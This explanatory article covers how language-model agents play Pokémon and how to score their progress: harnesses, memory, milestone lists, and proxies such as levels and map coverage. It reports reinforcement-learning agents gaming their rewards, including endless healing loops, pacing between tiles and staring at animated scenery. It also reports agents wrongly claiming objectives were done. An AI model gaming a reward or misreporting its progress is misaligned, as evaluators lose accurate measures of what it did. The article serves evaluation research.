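# Evaluating language-model agents in Pokémon and other long video games

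## How does a language model play a video game?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, and most current ones also take in images. Since early 2025, AI companies, university groups and hobbyists have tested these models by having them play long video games, especially the Pokémon role-playing games, which first appeared on Nintendo's Game Boy in 1996. A person takes roughly 25 hours to finish one of these games. To do the same, a model has to make thousands of separate decisions while reading the screen, finding its way around, keeping track of what happened hours earlier and pursuing the same goal throughout. It is hard to tell what a finished game proves about the model, because luck, the software around the model and the walkthroughs in its training data can all contribute.

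### The agent loop

A language model receives text and pictures and returns text, so somebody has to write a program, called a harness, that shows it the game and turns its replies into button presses. A model that repeatedly observes the game, acts and sees the result is called an agent. In *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says the harness includes this loop, the tools, the management of the model's working text and any guardrails.

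The game runs in an emulator, software that imitates the console. David Hershey of Anthropic published *Claude Plays Pokemon*, starter code with a minimal version of the loop for Pokémon Red. The program takes a screenshot from the emulator, reads some facts about the game from the emulator's memory, and sends both to Claude. Claude replies with an explanation and a command. The program carries out the command, then repeats the process with a new screenshot.

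A console stores the character's coordinates, the team's health, the money and the items as numbers in memory, which an emulator lets other software read. Some harnesses use these numbers to give the model the character's location in plain text, so it doesn't have to work that out from the screenshot. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* explains that Claude gets no input between screenshots, so it receives neither the animation of the character walking nor the sound of the character bumping into a tree.

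*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models this arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting without seeing everything. At each moment the emulator is in some state *s*. The agent sees only an observation *E*(*s*), the picture on the screen, and picks an action *a* from seven buttons (the four directions, A, B and Start). The game then moves to a new state *s′* with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). Many different states produce the same picture. A screenshot of the character standing in a field doesn't show how much health the team has left, or whether the guard two towns back has already been given a drink. An agent that looks only at the latest picture can't tell these situations apart, so it needs some kind of memory.

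Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, published the full log of a run in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 played a Chinese fan translation of Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red. Hu used a minimal harness. On each turn, it gave the model one screenshot, enlarged to twice its size, and the model's own notes. The model also had standing instructions of about 350 words, one tool for pressing buttons and another for rewriting its notes. It got no text from the game's memory, no map and no pathfinding.

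At turn 78 the model had just taken Bulbasaur, its first Pokémon, from a table in Professor Oak's laboratory.

- **Observation:** the laboratory, with the player's rival standing below the character, and the notes so far.
- **Reasoning:** the rival was about to pick Charmander and start a battle, and a scripted scene would set this off by itself.
- **Buttons:** none for the moment. In this harness the model waits by calling the button tool with an empty list.
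- **Updated notes:** win the battle, leave the laboratory, go north along Route 1 to Viridian City, fetch Oak's Parcel from the shop and bring it back to Oak.

The next screenshot showed the rival with Charmander, and the model continued playing. Nothing on the screen had mentioned a parcel yet, so that detail came from the model's training data. Most turns involve more key presses than this one. Fable 5 averaged 3.3 keys per call, typically pressing A five times to get through a conversation or up five times to walk along a corridor.

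An expert harness uses the same loop but gives the model much more help. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue, and Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes it. Zhang's software keeps a labelled map of every tile the agent has explored. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticises the first one's play. Other copies, each with its own prompt, plan routes and solve boulder puzzles.

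### Context compaction and notes

Claude keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic points out that the harness therefore has to resend the earlier turns, the instructions and the tool descriptions for each reply. In the middle of Hu's run, a typical call carried about 18,700 tokens of history (a token is a word or a piece of one) and about a thousand new ones. The history grows with each turn. Eventually it reaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, its context window, or, as He (2026) observes in *Context engineering*, the developer starts paying for text that no longer helps.

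The problem persists even with a larger context window. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, but in Zhang's harness it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its context had grown well past 100,000 tokens. Google's researchers call this observation anecdotal, and it concerns one model from 2025. Still, it fits with harness builders' practice of keeping the working text much shorter than the model allows.

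Harnesses shorten the text through context compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary. After every 20 turns, Hu's harness prompts the model to write down where it is, what has and hasn't worked, and what it plans to do next. The harness then deletes those 20 turns, including the pictures, and continues from the summary. Zhang's harness summarises every 100 turns and also compresses the summaries every 1,000 turns. Anthropic distinguishes compaction from a full reset, in which a new agent starts with only a handover document in its context.

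Information is lost when summaries are themselves summarized, so the model also keeps notes. These are stored outside the history, and the model sees them on every turn, however the history changes. Early in Hu's run, the character walked into a ledge on Route 1 and couldn't get north. The model tried other points along the ledge, found the gap, and noted that ledges can only be crossed downward. That note survived dozens of compactions, and the model never got stuck at a ledge again.

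Notes also preserve mistakes. In an earlier trial of Hu's, a small model wrongly noted that all movement directions fail. It then relied on that note instead of the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the attempt. The instructions now tell the model to treat its notes as its own past guesses.

### Steps, frames and runs

A step is one pass through the loop, in which the model makes one decision. How much play fits into a step depends on the harness. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), the agent, which was not a language model, could press exactly one button per step. The software held the button for 8 frames and released it for 16. The Game Boy draws about 60 frames a second, so the agent made a decision about every 0.4 seconds of game time. It took five steps to walk five tiles, which Fable 5 could do in one. *The PokeAgent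 Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) found that Pokémon projects report "steps", "actions" and "turns" without shared definitions.

Projects also differ in whether the game keeps running while the model thinks. The best-known public projects, with Claude, GPT and Gemini models, froze the emulator between actions, so a model could deliberate for any length of time without a penalty in the game. Karten and colleagues kept the game running in their competition, a race through the opening of Pokémon Emerald, so slow reasoning loses time.

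A run is one attempt from a fixed starting point. It ends when the agent finishes, when it reaches a limit on steps, time or money, or when somebody gives up on it. A run rarely ends in a loss because Pokémon has no real "game over". If the whole team faints, the player wakes up at the last Pokémon Center visited, a kind of free hospital, and keeps playing. An agent can stay stuck in a cave almost indefinitely, so a person has to decide when that counts as failure. Hu, for instance, set a cap of 2,000 turns.

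### The structure of a Pokémon game

The player controls a young trainer, seen from above on a grid of tiles. The trainer chooses one of three Pokémon and sets out across a region of towns, roads, forests and caves. Wild Pokémon appear at random in grass, on water and underground. The player can fight them, run away, or try to catch them with a Poké Ball and add them to a party of up to six. The first games have 151 species. Other trainers along the way challenge the player, who can't run from those battles.

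The two sides fight in turns. Each Pokémon knows at most four moves, and each move has a limited number of uses before the Pokémon needs to recover. Instead of attacking, the player can use an item or switch to another member of the party. Types work rather like rock-paper-scissors. For example, a water move does double damage to a fire Pokémon. Winning earns experience points, which raise a Pokémon's level. A higher level brings better statistics, new moves and sometimes evolution into another species.

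Eight of the towns have a gym, whose leader awards a badge to anyone who beats them. Getting from gym to gym is often harder than the gym battle, because the map opens up only gradually. Some paths, for example, are blocked by small trees that only the move Cut can remove. To use Cut in Zhang's first run, Gemini had to complete an errand aboard a ship to get the item that teaches it, work out which species could learn it, catch one, put it in the party and teach it the move. Other areas need a key from elsewhere. The seventh gym stays locked until the player has searched three floors of an abandoned mansion. A player with all eight badges may face the Elite Four, four strong trainers fought in a row without a visit to a Pokémon Center, and then the champion. When people report that a model has "finished" a Pokémon game, they usually mean that it beat the champion.

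### Why evaluators use long games

Most tests of language models are lists of unrelated questions. The model answers each one in a fresh context, so a mistake on one question doesn't affect its answers to the others.

Decisions in a game depend on each other. If a task required 1,000 correct decisions in a row, the same 99% model would succeed with probability 0.99^1000, or about one time in 23,000. Pokémon is much more forgiving, since a player can undo most mistakes with some extra work. The result therefore depends on whether the agent notices that something has gone wrong and recovers. Karten and colleagues list failures of this kind, such as errors that spread through an agent's memory, or an agent that keeps switching between goals. They argue that tests in coding and mathematics miss these failures because the questions are independent. That is fair for lists of questions, but less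 so for coding in general. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes coding agents that work in harnesses over dozens or hundreds of turns, where an early mistake can also affect later work.

A choice can also have consequences much later in the game. In one of Zhang's runs, Gemini chose Charmander, a fire Pokémon, at the start. It then lost to the second gym leader, Misty, who uses water Pokémon, which are strong against fire. Gemini spent over 24 hours training two other Pokémon before it won the rematch. The agent also can't see much of the information it needs to choose well, including opponents' teams and everything on the map that it hasn't visited.

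The outcome is still easy to check, because nobody has to judge how well the model played. Ashok and colleagues give each of their tasks a completion function *C*(*s*), which equals 1 when the game is in the desired state and 0 otherwise, and they implement it by comparing screen images. Other evaluators can read the badge count directly from the game's memory.

There is some evidence that Pokémon measures something other tests don't. Two underlying factors account for over 90% of the variation in a table of 83 models' scores on 49 benchmarks. When Karten and colleagues added models' ratings in Pokémon battles, the same two factors captured only 27% of the variation in those ratings. However, the comparison covers only 16 models and uses two-player battles rather than the long adventure, so it provides little evidence about exploration or memory. The long game also has a statistical drawback,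 because a run that takes weeks gives something closer to one observation of a model than to the thousand it would give by answering a thousand independent questions.

AI researchers were interested in games long before language models existed. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) cites the landmark systems for Atari games (2015), Go (2016) and StarCraft II (2019). All of them relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts itself so that rewarded actions become more likely. Pleines and colleagues trained their Pokémon Red agent this way, using rewards they had designed by hand, and it reached the city with the second gym. Hershey told Engadget that he instead wanted to see how Claude copes when it has to "work over a very long period of time", in a game nobody had trained it to play. He began experimenting in 2024, and Anthropic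 presented the results with its new model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the model had a basic memory, the pixels of the screen, and functions for pressing buttons and navigating. It won three badges, whereas Claude 3.0 Sonnet had failed to leave the house where the game begins. Anthropic plotted progress through a series of game events against the number of interactions, and Google later plotted Gemini's runs in much the same way.

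## Which milestones count as progress?

Pokémon has no running score. Ten hours into a game, a player has some badges, some money and a team, but the screen shows no number for how much of the adventure is behind them. Evaluators therefore make up a score of their own. They choose a list of events, the milestones, write a program that notices when each one happens, and count:

completion = (milestones reached ÷ milestones on the list) × 100

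Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Orak*, a benchmark of 12 video games, use this formula for the opening of Pokémon Red. The agent's task is to beat Brock, the first gym leader, and these are the 12 milestones:

1. Leave the player's house
2. Meet Professor Oak
3. Choose a first Pokémon
4. Finish the first battle against the rival
5. Arrive in Viridian City
6. Receive Oak's parcel
7. Deliver the parcel to Oak
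8. Obtain the Town Map
9. Buy a Poké Ball
10. Catch a new Pokémon
11. Arrive in Pewter City
12. Beat Brock

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached ten of them in each of its three trials, so it scored 83.3.

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten and colleagues express the same count as a reinforcement-learning reward. The agent earns +1 for each milestone, and its total is the sum of γ^t × r_t over all steps, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards worth less when it is below 1. With γ = 0.999, a milestone at step 1,000 would add about 0.37. Karten and colleagues set γ to 1, so the total is the number of milestones reached, however long the agent took. They use time only to rank agents that reach every milestone.

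### Detecting a milestone

The emulator's memory is usually the best place to check whether an agent has reached a milestone. Pokémon Red stores the eight badges as eight bits of a single byte, and each bit stays on once the player has won that badge. Park and colleagues also read the agent's location, team and bag from memory, but those can change back. The map number for Pewter City disappears as soon as the agent leaves, so the program has to record the arrival when it happens. Buying a Poké Ball is even harder to verify, because a ball in the bag may have been picked up from the ground in Viridian Forest.

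Another method is to match dialogue. The emulator in *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the PokéAgent work, also exposes the text of conversations. A program can check for the sentence in which a character hands over an item. This helps detect events that leave no obvious trace elsewhere, but it depends on the exact wording. For instance, the English sentence would not appear in the Chinese translation that Hu used. The image comparison that Ashok and colleagues use has a similar weakness because it relies on the screen looking as expected.

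Viewers of Claude's livestreamed runs tracked the step counts themselves. People can recognise events for which nobody has written a detector, but they have to make judgement calls, such as whether an agent has reached a cave if it walks in and straight back out.

Evaluators shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its progress, whichever method they choose. Karten and colleagues built a separate verification agent into their harness because the main agent sometimes treated an objective as finished when it wasn't. They also tried harnesses designed for programming, such as Claude Code, and found that agents in them frequently misjudged their progress.

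### Comparing the lists

The published lists differ in the game, the number of events and the place where they stop.

| Source | Game | Milestones | Last milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Red | 12 | First badge (Brock) |
| *SpeedrunBench* | Red/Blue | 13 | First badge (Brock) |
| Karten and colleagues, *The PokeAgent Challenge* | Emerald | 15 | First badge (Roxanne) |
| Karten and colleagues, *Continual Harness* | Red | 18 | Third badge |
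| Karten and colleagues, *Continual Harness* | Emerald | 31 | Third badge |

A simple list of milestones for a whole game would have nine events, the eight badges and the championship. Ashok and colleagues also asked their agent to play whole games, in their case two fan-made ones, but their first major milestone comes much earlier, when the player obtains a first Pokémon. Their agent didn't reach even that milestone in either game. With so few events near the start, a list can't distinguish an agent that almost obtained a Pokémon from one that never left the first room.

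The same achievement can therefore produce very different percentages. An agent that has just delivered Oak's parcel has reached seven of the 12 milestones in *Orak* (58%) but none on the nine-event list (0%). An agent that has just beaten Brock scores 100% on the *Orak* list, if it has skipped no milestones, but only 11% on the nine-event list.

Two milestone lists can differ even when they cover the same stretch of the same game. *Orak* and *SpeedrunBench* both run from the start of the game to Brock, with 12 and 13 events respectively, so their halfway marks may fall at different points. Numbering can also differ within one paper. In the 18-event list for Red in *Continual Harness*, the third badge is number 18. A training experiment in the same paper uses another numbering, in which beating the rival in Cerulean City is number 24 and meeting Bill, a Pokémon researcher who lives nearby,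 is number 30, even though both events come before the third badge.

Small differences in percentage also look more precise than they are. In *Orak*, GPT-5 averaged 88.9 and three human novices averaged 86.1. In three playthroughs, GPT-5 reached 32 of 36 milestones, and the novices reached 31 in their three. In *Continual Harness*, the median Gemini Flash run covered 80% of the Emerald list with one version of a harness that rewrites itself during play. With a minimal harness, which supplied screenshots, a text map of nearby tiles, buttons and a generic prompt, the median run covered 77%, a difference of about one event on the 31-event list.

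### Unequal distances between milestones

A completion percentage gives every milestone equal weight, but the work needed to get from one to the next varies enormously. When Claude Opus 4.5 played Pokémon Red on a public livestream, it needed about 1,000 steps for Mt. Moon, the cave between the first two gyms. The whole game up to Silph Co., an office tower where the player has to find a key card, took about 29,000 steps, and Silph Co. itself took about 50,000. The Safari Zone, a wildlife park that many viewers had expected to be the main obstacle, took only 8,000. The Cinnabar Mansion, which holds the key to the seventh gym, took about 112,000.

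On the nine-event list, the second and seventh badges each add 11 points. Opus 4.5 had to get through Mt. Moon to earn the second and the mansion to earn the seventh, and the mansion took roughly 112 times as many steps as Mt. Moon. Its score would have risen steadily at first and then stayed flat for months, although the agent was making decisions the whole time.

Agents with equal scores can also differ this much. Both Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four. Entering it requires all eight badges, so both had 8 of 9 events, or 89%. Opus 4.6 got there in about 30,000 steps, while Opus 4.5 spent about 199,000 on the stretches above alone. The harness changed from time to time, so the difference may not be due entirely to the model. Opus 4.6 then spent months in Victory Road without getting out. Its score would have stayed at 89% the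 whole time, making it look nearly finished.

These distances vary between agents. If Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in 30,000 steps, the mansion must have taken it far fewer than 112,000. Gemini models show a similar spread. Karten and colleagues report that in Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of bad assumptions around a lighthouse and spent 16,403 turns before obtaining one badge. With the same harness, Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half as many turns.

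### When a finer list changes the ranking

Adding more milestones seems like an obvious improvement, since it gives credit for progress between badges. But it can also change who wins.

Three of the 12 events in *Orak* aren't necessary for beating Brock: obtaining the Town Map, buying a Poké Ball and catching a new Pokémon. Suppose agent A skips all three and beats Brock, while agent B does all three but loses to Brock until its budget runs out. On a list of only the nine necessary events, A scores 9 and B scores 8.

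| | Nine necessary events | All 12 events |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, beats Brock | 100% | 75% |
| Agent B, never beats Brock | 89% | 92% |

On the longer list, the agent that failed at the task scores 17 points higher than the one that succeeded. Something like this could plausibly happen in practice. DeepSeek-R1 scored exactly 75 in all three of its *Orak* trials, and a reader can't tell from that score alone whether it beat Brock every time or never did.

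The optional events are arguably worth including, because catching Pokémon is a large part of the game and an agent that never does it may struggle later. But a score that includes them measures something like breadth of play, and the evaluator should say so.

If every milestone were necessary and had to happen in a fixed order, a finer list couldn't reverse the ranking of two single runs, because the run that got further would have reached everything the other one had. Extra events could only break ties. A finer list could still reverse the ranking of two agents' average scores. For example, with four milestones and two runs per agent, agent A might reach all four in one run and only the first in the other, an average of 2.5 out of 4, or 63%. Agent B might reach two in both runs, or 50%. If an evaluator then adds four small events between the first and second milestones, A's runs score 8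 and 1 out of 8, an average of 56%, and B's runs both score 6, or 75%. B now leads on the same runs because it crossed the stretch with the new events twice and A crossed it once.

The number of milestones in each part of the game determines how much that part counts toward progress, whether or not anyone intended this weighting. A part with many listed events counts for much more than a long dungeon with a single event at the end.

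### Milestones without a fixed order

Pokémon only partly fixes the order of events. In Cerulean City, for example, the player can fight Misty, the gym leader, before or after visiting Bill. Karten and colleagues say that runs reach their milestones "roughly monotonically", meaning mostly but not always in order.

Progress is hard to chart when agents can reach milestones in different orders. Suppose the list has Misty as milestone 1 and Bill as milestone 2. Agent X beats Misty at step 1,000 and meets Bill at step 2,000. Agent Y meets Bill at step 1,000 and beats Misty at step 2,000. If the chart joins the events in the order they happened, X's line rises from 1 to 2, but Y's line falls from 2 to 1 even though Y hasn't lost any progress. Swapping the two milestones on the axis would fix Y's line but make X's fall.

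There are several rules that guarantee a line which never goes down. At step 1,500, when each agent has finished exactly one of the two tasks, they produce these values:

| Rule | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Count the milestones reached | 1 | 1 |
| Take the highest-numbered milestone reached | 1 | 2 |
| Count milestones only up to the first gap | 1 | 0 |

Y is ahead of X, level with it or behind it, depending on the rule. All three rules give the same ranking again by step 2,000, when both agents have done both tasks. The choice of rule therefore makes no difference to runs that complete the list, but it matters for runs that stop partway and for comparisons of how quickly two agents reached a particular place. Whether the line on a chart of Pokémon progress rises smoothly also depends partly on which rule the person who drew it chose.

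The progress of Claude Opus 4.7, which finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, was particularly hard to plot because the model often left a dungeon when it ran into difficulty, did something else and came back later. At one point it left Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, to fetch a move that lights up caves. Counting a dungeon's steps from the first entrance to the final exit includes these errands, while counting from the last entrance leaves out the failed attempts. Either method can be defended, but dungeon step counts from two logs are comparable only if both use the same one.

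### Weights and dependency graphs

One possible fix is to weight each milestone by the time a person takes to reach it from the previous one. If that time is t_i for milestone i, the weight is w_i = t_i ÷ (the sum of all the times), and the score is the sum of the weights of the milestones reached. Karten and colleagues publish the times at which a record-setting human reached each of their 15 milestones, which is enough to calculate these weights for the opening of Emerald.

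Their best human player reached the first badge in 18 minutes, and *Continual Harness* cites a record of about 61 minutes for the route to the third. If the list of 31 milestones begins with the same 15 events, an agent that has just won the first badge has 48% of the milestones but only about 30% of the weighted score. This is a rough estimate, since the two times may come from different players.

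Weighting by human time would also deal with the optional events in *Orak*. A record-setting player would skip the Town Map, so it would have no weight, and the agent that beat Brock would rank first. But the weights depend on whose time is used. An average player needed 82 minutes for the route that took the best player 18. The extra time is probably not spread evenly along the route, because a newcomer has to explore and read everything, while a record holder already knows the map.

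The bigger assumption is that what takes people a long time also takes agents a long time. Opus 4.5 spent 14 times as many steps in the Cinnabar Mansion as in the Safari Zone, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for human players. Weights based on an agent's own steps would reflect what was hard for that agent, but they could be out of date with the next model. If the weights came from Opus 4.5's steps, the mansion would count for more than half of the route up to that point, and its share might be very different if they came from Opus 4.6's.

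A dependency graph instead shows which milestones the game requires before others, with an arrow from each milestone to any that depend on it. Using Cut on the tree in front of the third gym requires both Misty's badge and the visit to Bill, so each would have an arrow to Cut, but there would be no arrow between them. An agent is then clearly ahead of another only if it has reached everything the other has and more. The graph doesn't rank X and Y at step 1,500, which seems right. It also identifies the events that the final goal depends on, so an evaluator can leave optional events out of the score.

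Building such a graph requires knowing every dependency in the game, including unusual routes and glitches that let a player skip a step. Karten and colleagues acknowledge "nonlinear dependencies" between objectives in Emerald, but the graph they publish connects types of task, such as navigation and battles, rather than individual milestones. A graph also doesn't measure distance, since Mt. Moon and the Cinnabar Mansion would each be one point in it.

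Evaluators could publish the step at which the agent reached each milestone along with the total score, which would be simpler and probably more useful. Readers could then apply their own weights or ordering rule, and could see whether a score of 75 included beating Brock.

None of this helps with events that aren't on the list. *Orak*, *The PokeAgent Challenge* and *SpeedrunBench* all stop at the first badge of a Pokémon game. There are practical reasons for stopping there. Karten and colleagues wanted teams to be able to test new ideas quickly and at reasonable cost, and six of the 22 teams in their competition completed the list. But a perfect score there is no evidence that an agent can solve the later puzzles, because it hasn't reached them. In Red, even Mt. Moon comes after the first badge. *Continual Harness* extends the route to the third badge, and Gemini Pro completed the Emerald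 version. In Red, the third badge still comes before Silph Co., the Cinnabar Mansion and Victory Road, where Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 got stuck for weeks or months.

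## What do team levels, map coverage and species caught add?

Claude Opus 4.5's badge count stayed the same while it was stuck in the Cinnabar Mansion. During a stretch like that, the team gains levels, the character walks over new or familiar ground, and unfamiliar species turn up in battles. An evaluator can read all of this from the emulator's memory at every step, which gives a continuous record of play between two badges. But each of these numbers can also rise while the agent gets no closer to the next gym.

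### Team levels

Every Pokémon has a level between 1 and 100, and the game stores the level of each party member. An evaluator who wants a single number has to combine up to six of them, usually by taking the sum, the mean or the highest. The choice matters more than it might seem:

| Party | Sum | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pokémon at level 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The same one plus a new catch at level 4 | 34 | 17 | 30 |
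| Six Pokémon at level 5 | 30 | 5 | 5 |

If a team has one high-level Pokémon, catching a low-level one raises the sum of the team's levels, nearly halves the mean and leaves the highest level unchanged. The sum can also be the same for one high-level Pokémon as for six low-level ones. The highest level is the most stable of the three measures, but it gives no information about the rest of the team.

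Team levels help distinguish agents that are stuck at the same gym. While Gemini trained for its rematch with Misty, its badge count stayed the same, but its team's levels would have risen. The levels of an agent that kept challenging Misty with the same team would have risen much more slowly.

However, an agent can gain levels by grinding, which means fighting weak wild Pokémon over and over. It can do this in the grass outside a town until its budget runs out. An agent that gets lost in a cave also gains levels, because wild Pokémon keep attacking it. A strong team may therefore result from good preparation or from being lost for a long time.

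### Map coverage

A program needs the character's horizontal and vertical position and the number of the current map to count the tiles an agent has visited. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) lists the memory addresses for all three. The map number is necessary because coordinates start again on every map, so the same pair can refer to one tile in a town and another inside a gym. Counting distinct map numbers gives a coarser measure, in which entering any new house adds as much as crossing a new route.

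Some evaluators report map coverage as a share instead of a count. *WISE* (2026), which tests an agent in the building game Minecraft, defines coverage as the share of map cells in the test region that the agent has visited or had in view. These shares are comparable only between maps of the same size. *WISE* uses one map of 128 × 128 cells and another of 384 × 384. Half of the small map is 8,192 cells, which would be less than 6% of the large one.

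Map coverage also depends on whether a tile counts once the agent has seen it or only once the agent has stepped on it. The Game Boy screen shows 10 by 9 tiles, so a single step into new territory can add nine or ten tiles seen but only one tile stepped on. If coverage is reported as a share of the map, the evaluator also has to decide whether the total includes places the agent can't reach yet, such as everything behind a locked door.

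Between badges, coverage helps to show whether an agent is still searching or just pacing. Mudireddy and Patibandla trained a small reinforcement-learning agent to find the tall grass near the first town. One version saw only the screen, and the other also received an image marking the tiles it had already visited. They trained each for 300,000 steps and reported three measures:

| | Screen only | With visited tiles marked |
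|---|---|---|
| Distinct positions per episode | 34.2 | 48.1 |
| Share of the town's tiles visited | 12% | 41% |
| Steps per distinct position | 4.8 | 3.1 |

All three improved, but by very different amounts. The number of positions rose by 41%, while the share of the town more than tripled. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which may be because the position count includes tiles outside the town. A reader's impression of how much the marked tiles helped would depend on which figure they saw.

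High map coverage isn't always a good sign, because a lost player may visit every corner of a cave. A player who knows the way to the next gym walks there directly and sees little else.

### Species seen and caught

The Pokédex, the game's encyclopedia, keeps separate lists of which of the 151 species the player has seen and which the player has owned, so an evaluator only needs to count the entries. The list of species seen grows almost automatically, because the game adds every opponent's Pokémon to it. Catching a Pokémon usually requires a decision, but gifts and evolutions also add to the list of species owned.

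A list of the species an agent owns is often more useful than a count. For example, an agent blocked by a small tree needs a Pokémon that can learn Cut, and the list shows whether it has one. Catching another species that can't learn Cut would raise the count but wouldn't help the agent get past the tree.

Catching unneeded Pokémon can hurt a run. *The Environment*, which documents a reinforcement-learning project on Pokémon Red, describes a planned route that relies on Lapras, a gift Pokémon from Silph Co., to cross water. The page lists catching too many other Pokémon as a game-ending risk, because there may be no room left for Lapras.

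Whether a catch is unnecessary also depends on the agent's assigned goals. In *Orak*, Park and colleagues prompt their agents with two main goals, becoming Champion and completing the Pokédex, but only one of the 12 milestones rewards catching a new Pokémon. An agent that catches ten species gets the same credit for catching Pokémon as an agent that catches one, even though it is closer to completing the Pokédex.

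### When the measures become rewards

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of these measures because the program tries to maximise them. Pleines and colleagues gave their Pokémon Red agent levels and coverage as both inputs and rewards. The agent started with the water Pokémon Squirtle, just after the delivery of Oak's parcel. At each step it received the current screen and two earlier ones, an image marking nearby tiles it had visited, the health and level of each party member, and a record of completed events. It didn't receive the species or moves of its Pokémon.

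The reward had four parts:

- **Events:** 2 points for each trainer battle or story step completed.
- **Exploration:** 0.005 points for each new tile.
- **Healing:** 2.5 times the fraction of health restored, added up over the party.
- **Levels:** 0.5 × min(*L*, 22 + (*L* − 22) ÷ 4), where *L* is the sum of the party's levels.

Under the last formula, each level adds 0.5 points until the party's levels total 22, which Pleines and colleagues considered reasonable for facing Misty. After that, each level adds only 0.125 points, to discourage grinding. An event adds as many points as 400 new tiles. When the party's total is low, catching a level-5 Pokémon adds 2.5 points, more than winning a battle against a trainer.

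Pleines and colleagues then changed the rewards or the starting Pokémon and trained each version five times. They compared the agents with 30 playthroughs by skilled people, using seven milestones that end in the city with the second gym. These are some of the averages:

| | Milestones (of 7) | Highest level | Tiles visited | Party size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 7.00 | 26.2 | 1,997 | 2.1 |
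| Agent without level reward | 4.60 | 27.5 | 4,560 | 1.6 |
| Standard agent | 4.19 | 27.5 | 4,275 | 3.5 |
| Agent without healing reward | 3.94 | 23.4 | 5,637 | 3.7 |
| Agent starting with Bulbasaur | 2.89 | 20.6 | 2,283 | 3.2 |
| Agent with tenfold exploration reward | 1.04 | 9.1 | 3,284 | 1.0 |
| Agent without exploration reward | 0.00 | 6.0 | 35 | 1.0 |

The standard agent visited more than twice as many tiles as the people did, and its strongest Pokémon had a slightly higher level than theirs, but it completed far fewer milestones. The agent with the widest coverage came fourth. Results varied a lot between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. Very low levels and almost no exploration clearly went with failure, but above that, higher levels and more exploration didn't reliably go with better results.

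Removing the level reward left the highest level practically unchanged but shrank the average party from 3.5 Pokémon to 1.6. This fits the exchange rates, since the reward for total levels had mainly encouraged the agent to catch more Pokémon, without making its best one stronger.

Without the exploration reward, the agent visited 35 tiles and achieved nothing. Multiplying the reward by ten was almost as bad. An event was then worth only as much as 40 new tiles, and the agent avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking. This agent beat Brock in 4% of attempts, compared with 99% for the standard agent.

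The healing reward produced the strangest behaviour. In Mt. Moon, the agent with Bulbasaur fought wild Zubats. Both Pokémon have moves that drain health from the opponent, so a battle could continue almost indefinitely, and the agent earned points each time Bulbasaur recovered health. It averaged 399 heals per episode, compared with 13 for the standard agent, and never reached the next city.

The timing of rewards also caused trouble. When the agent could choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is much better against Brock. Charmander was one step closer, so the reward for having a Pokémon arrived sooner. Beating Brock took more than 3,000 steps, and the discount factor of 0.997 used in training shrinks a reward 3,000 steps away to about 0.0001 of its value.

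Peter Whidden, a co-author of the Pleines paper, had run into a similar problem in an earlier project. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces his account. The project rewarded the agent for seeing new images rather than reaching new tiles. The program kept a collection of shrunken screenshots and compared each new screen with the closest ones. If none was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the program added the screen to the collection.

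This worked indoors, where the agent quickly learned to leave the starting room. Outside, it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and people walking around kept producing screens that counted as new. Standing there earned more reward than walking to the next town. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for how much a screen had to differ to earn a reward. The agent then explored the rest of the map, but according to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, it also learned to run from every battle because it was rewarded only for new sights. Whidden had to add another reward.

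Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an agent that keeps watching a screen full of random noise. Dharna and colleagues note that it required random animation, an agent that observed raw pixels and a reward for novelty. Counting the tiles an agent reaches would avoid this problem, because the agent has to move to reach a new one. But when Mudireddy and Patibandla rewarded movement, their agent learned to pace between two tiles, collecting a small reward for each step.

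These cases all arise because training changes how the agent plays. In ordinary play, map coverage and team levels tend to rise as the player travels and wins battles on the way to something else, so they are good evidence of progress. Training on these measures, however, reinforces whatever raises them most easily, which may not involve progress at all.

The same problem can affect an evaluation when it uses a quantity that training has targeted. Mudireddy and Patibandla penalised their agent for returning to the same tile and for repeating button patterns, then counted "loop episodes", defined by repeated visits and repeated patterns. The share of such episodes fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. The penalties clearly reduced looping, but Mudireddy and Patibandla give no success rates for the agent without the penalties, so it's hard to know whether the agent also played better.

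More careful tuning can get an agent much further. The project behind *The Environment* produced an agent that beats Pokémon Red with the help of scripts that give it unlimited money, throw away surplus items and solve the boulder puzzles. *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, from the same project, reports winning runs with any one script removed, but no sufficiently stable run without all of them. It calls exploration rewards powerful but hard to tune. The software periodically clears its record of visited tiles, after which old ground earns a reward again, so the tile count is a training signal and doesn't measure coverage over the whole game.

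Language models that play Pokémon usually haven't been trained to raise their team levels or map coverage, so these numbers are probably a more trustworthy record of their play than they would be for agents trained to raise them. They could become less trustworthy if a developer kept adjusting a harness until its coverage score went up.

### Ineffective moves

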